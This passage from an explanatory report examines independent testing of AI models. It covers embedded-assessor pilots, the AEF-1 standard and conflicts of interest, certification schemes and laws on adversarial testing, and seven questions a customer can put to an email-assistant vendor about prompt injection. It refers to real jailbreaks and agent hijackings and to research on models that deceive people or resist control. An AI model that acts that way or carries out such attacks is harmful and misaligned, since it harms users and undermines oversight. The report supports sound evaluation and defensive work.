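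The letter's five conditions can be compared with the terms of a real agreement, Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI. Transluce published those terms on November 13 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Condition in the letter | Terms of the OpenAI–Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| **Independence:** AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and don't tie payment to its findings | OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers computing, equipment and workspace; OpenAI must approve the staff |
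| **Several viewpoints:** a company embeds more than one organization and lets them disclose disagreements | OpenAI chose four organizations for its first round |
| **Transparency:** evaluators publish methods, findings and terms, with deletions only for a limited time and for stated reasons | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request deletion of any nonpublic information, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
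| **Protection from retaliation:** evaluators are safe from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings | Transluce can take disputes to executives and a board committee; its summary mentions no protection from lawsuits |
| **Access:** evaluators can use the same systems, data and spaces as senior staff who assess risk, and talk to employees in private | Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides; Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's |

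The pilot falls furthest short on access, but it gives Transluce some useful rights. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The board's safety committee will also receive the unredacted report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the other three organizations as Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and will also be free to publicly explain the limits of their work.

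NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics were not satisfied with the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

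These restrictions matter most for claims about what a developer left out. An outsider can check a published attack success rate from logs, but usually has to talk to staff to learn that an engineer ran an unreported test with worse results. Transluce and Apollo are also studying whether models deceive people or resist control, rather than whether attackers can hijack them, so the email vendor's customers can't rely on either project as a test of prompt injection.

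### The AEF-1 standard

The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the Forum published on December 4, 2025, as an example of how to put such conditions in writing. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and a group at Princeton University among the Forum's founding members.

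Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs enough technical access to test the property it is evaluating. It must be free of the tested company's organizational and financial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It must also choose its own methods, control the analysis, and publish enough detail for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio applies these requirements by testing a version as close as possible to the product, with safeguards and tools in place, and requesting another version without safety filters. It says publicly if its access was inadequate.

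The letter names three early uses of the standard: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a risk report by METR, and SecureBio's principles. All three organizations are founding members of the Forum, so the examples don't show that the standard has spread beyond the people who wrote it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 allows serious conflicts of interest. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the tested company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

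Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's link leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have reported the talks even though the question didn't require it. Readers need a disclosure standard mainly for evaluators who wouldn't report such talks unless asked.

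AEF-1 also bars the tested company from controlling an assessor, but it does not expressly bar the company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, a customer comparing OpenAI and Anthropic would want to know about the investment.

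### Money, deadlines and the wish to be asked back

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. METR takes no money from the leading developers, and SecureBio discloses the money it accepts from companies for some projects. Rules like these prevent the crudest form of influence, paying a tester more for a favorable report.

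An evaluator that refuses payment still faces a subtler pressure, because the developer decides whom to invite next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote a new law creating a registry of AI evaluators, told CalMatters that evaluators admit to being careful because "we want them to let us back in" (her paraphrase). The remark appears in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames this dependence on developers for short deadlines and limited access.

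Personal ties add to suspicion about testers' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an oil company's critics if they had similar ties to the oil industry.

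AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people from leading developers are well qualified to test models. This is a fair point, because a ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would deprive many evaluators of some of their best testers. A more workable rule might bar these people only from testing their former employer's products.

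Testers are already short of time and equipment. Some told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several groups may have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use. OpenAI itself sees a need for more organizations with specialized expertise and stable funding.

Testing methods are also new. According to UK AISI, an international network of government institutes completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators only in July 2026. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary. Those evaluations could easily miss an attack that works one time in fifty. An independent tester can make the same mistakes as a vendor with judges and repeated attacks, so customers should ask both for the same details.

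The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by AI companies or vendors they select. To change who chooses the testers, it recommends a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned the tests, evaluators would have less reason to please developers, but they would depend on the clearinghouse, so its funding and management would need checking too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

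### When a tested company owns the testing tool

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the question of ownership. The deal announced in March 2026 was still subject to the usual closing conditions, but Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended users move to Promptfoo.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to keep supporting many companies' models. Anyone can check whether they keep that promise, and there is no sign so far that OpenAI has weakened the tool to make its own models look better.

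However, Promptfoo is no longer an independent evaluator, because OpenAI owns it. Under the letter's first condition, an AI company must not own an embedded evaluator, even one that tests its competitors. On Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1 would not expressly forbid Promptfoo's staff from evaluating an Anthropic model. The letter's rule is better here, since OpenAI gains when a rival looks weak.

The public has also lost an independent source of test results. Promptfoo's earlier jailbreak tests of GPT-5.2 produced figures that OpenAI's system card lacked. If Promptfoo ran such tests today, the results would come from inside OpenAI.

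A separate tester who runs Promptfoo can read the open code, choose the attacks, replace the judge and keep the logs. But OpenAI could still train its models on Promptfoo's attacks, deliberately or through its daily use of the tool, and the models could then do better on a Promptfoo scan than on other tests. OpenAI also influences which new attacks the tool gets and when. The tester can reduce both risks by adding attacks from a source that no developer owns and reporting those results separately.

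### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to restrict who gets access to their models. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who can retrain a model or study its classifiers may learn how to get around its safeguards, and that a leak would help criminals. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

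Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. If ten groups each want a different version of the model, the engineers who help them may have less time to fix the problems they find.

Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries can solve most of these problems. Developers can give auditors temporary accounts, record what they open, show them sensitive documents in a supervised room, and appoint one person to coordinate the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes auditing that combines deep access with strong security. These precautions address the concern about leaks. Protecting secrets doesn't justify letting a developer approve an evaluator's conclusions, since the developer can delete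 specific facts instead.

### Researchers nobody invited

Researchers who test a product without the company's invitation don't have to worry about being invited back, but they take other risks. Terms of service often forbid users to get around a product's protections, which a red team has to try to do. A company that sees the attempts may close the account before the researcher has finished.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers feared account suspension or legal action for good-faith work. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test responsibly and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts for such testing (a technical safe harbor). Researchers need both protections because a company that doesn't sue can still end a study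 by blocking the account.

Hundreds of people signed a letter in support, but change has been slow. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI red teaming from a law against bypassing digital locks, saying that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. Researchers therefore still depend largely on each company's promises.

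*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. FLARE-AI, a platform for reporting flaws in AI systems, is one attempt at a common channel.

A shared reporting system is especially useful for prompt injection, because attacks that beat a strong model often work on other companies' models too. A researcher who reports such an attack to only one developer leaves the other developers' customers exposed. A standard form that recorded the exact model version, the settings and the number of attempts could also help with disputes like the one over the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, because a neutral expert could try to reproduce the jailbreak.

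Bug bounties partly fill the gap, but companies decide what they cover. Anthropic's program for its constitutional classifiers paid for universal jailbreaks, so someone who found a way to steal a single user's email would not have qualified. Broad programs bring in many duplicate and mistaken reports, which burden a small company. The email vendor could start narrowly by letting anyone attack a test account of their own, provided they touch nobody else's data and report what they find. It could then publish how many reports it received, how many were valid, and how long the repairs took.

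## What certificates, standards and laws require

A customer who can't judge test results may ask the email vendor for a certificate. Some certificates confirm that a company has a process for testing its products, while others confirm that a particular product withstood attacks by a stated kind of attacker. A vendor could earn the first kind by testing on schedule and filing the results, even if its assistant obeyed every hostile email.

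### Common Criteria, an older way to certify products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions of use. A licensed laboratory then examines and attacks the product. A national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

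The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, which differ in how capable an attacker the product must resist. At the second level, the laboratory must find the product "resistant to attacks performed by an attacker possessing Basic attack potential". At the fifth, the attacker has "High" attack potential.

Laboratories measure attack potential by adding up points for the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. On the general scale, a day's work scores 0 points and a month's work 4. A layperson scores 0, an expert 6, and a team of experts from several fields 8. If the laboratory finds a usable attack that scores fewer than 10 points in total, the product fails even the lowest level. To pass the highest level, it must have no usable attack that scores below 25.

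No laboratory has scored attacks on the email assistant, but the scale is easy to apply. An attack by a competent person (3 points) who buys a subscription and experiments for a week (1 point) would score 4. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, so it would score 0 for time and at most 8 for expertise. If it needed only public information and ordinary computers, GPT-5.5 could not get even the lowest rating for resisting such jailbreaks.

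A Common Criteria certificate also names the exact version tested, and the issuing body normally publishes a report on the evaluation and the security target, which states what the vendor promised. Customers need to read the security target because the vendor chooses which threats it covers. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a well-regarded certificate under requirements meant for systems whose users were not hostile. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that few computers connected to the internet fit that description.

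An AI certificate could adopt the graded attacker, the named version and the outside laboratory, but other parts would need to change. Evaluations often take many months, which is too slow for a system like GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI replaced with a new version under the same name within weeks. The points for an attacker's expertise would need regular revision as attack software improves, and the laboratory would have to report success rates and numbers of attempts.

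### What current schemes check

The email vendor is more likely to offer one of the following than a Common Criteria certificate.

| Scheme | What it requires about testing | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Procedures to identify "susceptibilities to newly discovered vulnerabilities" | An accounting firm | Usually every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company must "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" | A certification body | Every year, with full renewal every three years |
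| ETSI EN 304 223 | Released systems "have been tested as part of a security assessment process" | The standard itself creates no certificate | Before release and after major updates |
| Cloud Security Alliance, STAR for AI | Its general cloud controls include "penetration testing by independent third parties" | The vendor at level 1; an outside auditor at level 2 | Level 2 follows the ISO/IEC 42001 cycle |
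| AIUC-1 | A testing program covering "adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts" | An accredited auditor and outside testers | Tests every three months; certificate renewed yearly |

SOC 2 is a report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. The criteria mention penetration testing (attacks by hired testers) only as one example of how a company might check itself. A vendor can therefore get a good SOC 2 report without anyone having tested its AI assistant against a malicious email. Companies usually show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

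ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. An auditor checks that the company has chosen its tests, written them down and carried them out. The company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for testing, but it doesn't include an attack success rate.

The European standards body ETSI based EN 304 223 on a British code of practice. Of these documents, it deals most directly with changes to a system. It calls for developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and it recommends independent testers. But a vendor that claims to follow the standard may have assessed its own compliance, and its testing could have consisted of a few hours with an old list of prompts.

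The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes vendors' answers to a long list of questions about AI controls. Level 1 requires only the vendor's own answers. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which an outside auditor mainly checks the management system. The public answers still help customers because they are specific enough to be contradicted if false.

AIUC-1 comes closest to the test that the email vendor's customers want. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 for AI agents and links it to insurance. It names prompt injection and requires outside testing every quarter. However, its central requirement sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum skill for the attacker. Two certified products may therefore have faced very different attacks, so a customer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

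### Adversarial testing under European law

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate each model, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

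Under the code, a provider sends the results to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, in a report on each model, but it has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A European customer therefore has no general right to read the adversarial tests that EU law requires.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can also demand access to a model and test it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a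 recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With its present staff, the office will probably check developers' documents far more often than it tests their models by attacking them.

The act has separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for these systems but did not delay enforcement of Article 55. An ordinary email assistant would not usually count as high-risk.

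### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

New York's law, for example, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

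These provisions don't specify an attacker, a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. A developer can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The public sees only summaries, although these can reveal a lot if the developer chooses to write them well.

The laws also cover only extreme harm. Under the New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon could qualify, but a prompt injection that steals one company's invoices would not.

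Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York exempts these reports from its public records law, so customers may learn of an incident only from the state's anonymized annual summaries. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on November 17, 2026, and that large developers must register by January 1.

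### The first audit duty, in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that resembles the other two but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

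The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the first state requirement for third-party audits of AI models. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. If the developer commits in its framework to two weeks of red teaming before each release, the auditor can check that the two weeks took place. The act doesn't require the auditor to attack the model or to decide whether two weeks were enough.

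An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit report must describe any material failure to comply, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

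Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is a real gain because an auditor who reads the logs can confirm that a developer ran its tests and followed up on the results, which outsiders now mostly have to take on trust. It is unclear whether there will be enough qualified auditors. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before the 2028 start.

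### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two California laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires anyone to be audited. AB 1405 sets up a state registry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must open by January 1, 2029, and that only registered people may then carry out the audits it covers. These are audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an expert who attacks the email assistant for two weeks would not necessarily be doing one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

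The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. It also expressly allows companies to operate in California without hiring such an organization.

The table shows who gets to see results under each of the main rules.

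| Rule | Testing duty | What the public sees | What a government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of the most advanced models | A summary in some cases, under the code | Model reports, and more on request |
| California SB 53 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework | Summaries of assessments and results | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
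| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois act, mostly from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Summaries and a redacted audit report | Incident reports, the redacted audit report and summaries of risks from internal use |
| US federal framework | None; participation is voluntary | No published rule | Results of tests that developers agree to |

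All these rules apply to the developers of the most advanced models. The email vendor only rents such a model, so none of the rules requires the vendor to test the finished assistant.

### A federal framework that the public can't read

The US has no equivalent law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House completed by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Like UK AISI's simulated break-ins, these tests provide no evidence about prompt injection, even if a vendor advertises its model as "government-tested".

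Outsiders also can't check how demanding the tests are. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signers included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation. They accept that the government may have to withhold some parts for national security, but argue that it must disclose the standards, requirements and process. They also warn that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

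The organizations have the better argument, because the government can keep its attack methods secret and still disclose which models it tests, which kinds of ability it measures, and what happens after a bad result. Without these facts, even a developer that took part in the testing and did well has little evidence to show its customers.

### Security claims without a reasonable basis

The email vendor must still follow general advertising law. Under a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company had no "reasonable basis" for it when making it. How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says tests prove its claim must have at least the tests it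 mentions.

The FTC has applied the rule to a claim about resisting attacks. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, said that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video of another person's face. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision agreed to an order that requires competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims again.

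A month earlier, the FTC had accused Evolv, a maker of AI-based security scanners, of deceiving schools about how well its scanners detected weapons. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The case shows that the law protects organizations that buy a product as well as individual consumers. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how much testing would have been enough.

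Under this approach, the email vendor can fairly safely say "we ran 520 automated attacks and none succeeded" if it is true. But the FTC also considers how a reasonable customer would understand the whole advertisement. If the sentence appears under the heading "Secure against prompt injection", the vendor needs evidence for the heading too, and 520 old jailbreak prompts sent to the rented model would be very weak evidence.

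New York's and Illinois's laws on advanced AI contain a narrower ban. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Neither law helps a customer who was misled about everyday security.

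Enforcement usually comes after customers have bought the product, and the FTC can pursue only a few companies. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, and only state attorneys general can enforce the three state AI laws, so a customer that wants its own remedy needs one in its contract.

### Whether certificates are worth having

The best argument for certificates is that they save work. If the email vendor has 200 customers and each spends two days examining its security, they spend 400 days in total, mostly reading the same documents. Two outside testers could instead attack the assistant for two weeks, a total of 20 working days, and all 200 customers could use the result. Small customers would gain the most because they couldn't afford their own test.

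A common certificate can also make products comparable, but only if it specifies the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the rule for success. Common Criteria specifies the type of attacker. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 let each company choose its own tests, so two vendors with the same certificate may differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

Certificates can also affect who pays for harm. An early version of SB 813 would have protected certified AI products from civil lawsuits over harm they caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the version that became law, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The final version is better for customers because immunity would have given companies less reason to fix weaknesses the test had missed. The enacted rule still gives careful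 companies some benefit.

Critics object that companies will do only what the checklist requires. This concern has some basis, because companies can meet most of the requirements in the schemes above with documents.

Standards also change slowly. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, but one new attacking model can make older test results outdated. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a sensible response. Frequent revision also has a drawback, because a certificate issued in March may not mean the same thing as one issued in September. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a related objection to California's laws, arguing that separate state standards would add to fragmentation while national and international ones are still developing.

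The hardest problem is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result, but auditors, like invited testers, still want to be asked back. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. The websites kept their seals, so visitors could not tell that checks had been skipped.

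*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Testing a language model is harder to standardize than measuring smoke, but a certificate scheme could still assign the laboratories itself and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the attacks.

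## How a customer without inside access can assess a vendor

Suppose a company with 40 employees is thinking of buying the email assistant. It can't inspect the vendor's systems or demand a cryptographic proof, but it can name the harm it most wants to avoid, question the vendor, read the public record, test the product with its own settings, limit what a successful attack could do, and agree on terms for later changes.

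### Start with the harm

The company should first list what a hijacked assistant could do and roughly what each event would cost. The assistant could forward a client's file to a stranger, delete mail, or put a criminal's bank details into an invoice summary. Suppose the company estimates that a leaked client file would cost $40,000.

Each kind of harm needs its own evidence. A test that checks only outgoing mail will miss false bank details in a summary, and a test that checks only for offensive language will miss problems in either. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guides, recommends judging each successful attack by the severity of the harm and the likelihood that someone will try it. OWASP's *AI security testing* also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

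### Seven questions for the vendor

The company can then send the vendor seven questions. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked the product, and what did they know? | "We use industry-leading tools" | "Two testers who knew how the filters worked sent emails from outside accounts" | The threat model in the test report |
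| How much could they try? | "Thousands of attacks" | "Two weeks, 50 goals, up to 300 attempts at each" | The test plan and a log with counts |
| Who or what judged success? | "Our AI checks every reply" | "A program searched outgoing mail for planted data, and a person read 200 of the failed attempts" | The scoring rule and the results of the hand check |
| Which version did they attack? | "The latest one" | "The release of November 12, with this model version and these filters and permissions" | A configuration record and a list of changes since |
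| What did they find? | "No issues" | "Three of the 50 goals worked, and this is what each attack did" | A dated list of findings |
| Did anyone retest the fixes? | "We have resolved everything" | "The testers spent two days on the old attacks and new variants, and none worked" | The retest report |
| Did an outsider do the testing? | "We work with top experts" | "This firm did, for a fixed fee, and we couldn't change its findings" | The firm's signed report and its publication terms |

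A vendor can write a strong answer in a minute, so the customer should also ask for the supporting documents. The vendor may reasonably refuse to send working attacks, but it can remove them from the report or show the full version on a video call.

"We haven't tested that" is a better answer than a vague yes, because the customer then knows what to test itself. A customer with time for only one question could ask, "What is the worst thing your testers made this product do, and what did you change afterward?" A vendor that has tested seriously should find this easy to answer.

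Published guides can help the company judge the replies. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is for organizations choosing a testing firm or tool, but a customer can apply it to the one its vendor used. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarizes the warning signs, which include standard jailbreak lists presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check only a model's text and not its actions. Good signs include custom attacks that turn up new findings, results others can reproduce, and people who verify the severe findings.

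The testing firm usd argues in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling" v1.0* (2026) that OWASP's guide divides AI products too neatly into simple and advanced ones, since even a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also thinks the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and neglects the ordinary software around the model. The firm sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in criticizing automated tools, but its point about the surrounding software is sound. The US government's testers hijacked ChatGPT Agent partly through ordinary software flaws.

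For a broader review, the company can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It should first read the section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence. The questionnaire accompanies a framework with 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A vendor could do well on most of this framework without strong evidence about prompt injection. For instance, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* ask for yearly independent assessments that include adversarial testing only "where applicable". The company should therefore send its seven questions as well.

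Long questionnaires also take vendors a lot of time. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of small Danish software firms, reports that clients sometimes accept a questionnaire in place of an audit report, and that vendors use a lot of resources answering questionnaires that are similar but not identical. A small vendor may answer seven specific questions more carefully than 200 general ones.

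### Whether questionnaires and ratings predict breaches

People who assess vendors for a living often distrust the answers they get. *State of 3rd Party Risk 2020*, a survey of 154 respondents by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, found that only 34 percent believed vendors' responses to questionnaires and 14 percent were confident that vendors met their security requirements. Yet RiskRecon reports that 81 percent of the firms said at least three-quarters of their vendors passed without exception. The survey measured opinions and did not measure breaches. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, so it benefits from these findings.

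Better evidence comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared organizations' answers about their own security with their later insurance claims. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. The likelihood of a breach was also 10 percent lower for each additional 25 percent of computers covered by intrusion-detection software.

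These are correlations, and organizations that rehearse probably take other precautions too. Still, the results suggest that self-reported answers carry some information, especially about how widely a company uses a protection. A yes-or-no question can stop being useful once nearly everyone answers yes. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) notes that this has happened with multi-factor login, which requires more than a password. Almost every organization now has it, so they differ in how strong it is and how many accounts it covers. The question "Do you red-team your AI?" will probably stop being useful for the same reason.

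Security rating companies scan an organization from outside for signs such as infected computers and turn them into a score, so the rating doesn't rely on the vendor's answers. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, compared 257 US hospitals that had suffered a breach with 331 similar ones that had not. On BitSight's rating scale, which runs from 250 to 900, each additional point was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of a breach in a given year. If that holds across the scale, 100 more points would be associated with about 45 percent lower odds.

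The estimates are very uncertain, however. For the hospitals with the lowest ratings, the 95 percent intervals for the yearly chance of a breach were more than 50 percentage points wide. For ratings of 450 or higher, the intervals included zero, and most hospitals scored above 600. A very low rating is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but a customer can learn little from the difference between 680 and 720.

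*Risky Business* (2019) also found that problems visible from outside correlate with security incidents, and suggests that both result from generally immature security. This is plausible, and it shows why ratings are of limited use here, since a vendor can secure its network well and still sell an assistant that follows malicious instructions in emails. All these studies concern ordinary breaches, so they don't show whether a vendor's answers about red teaming predict how well its product resists prompt injection.

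### How to read the public record

The company should next look for the vendor's security notices, its list of product changes, its policy on reporting flaws, and anything outside researchers have published about the product. It should also read the system card of the rented model.

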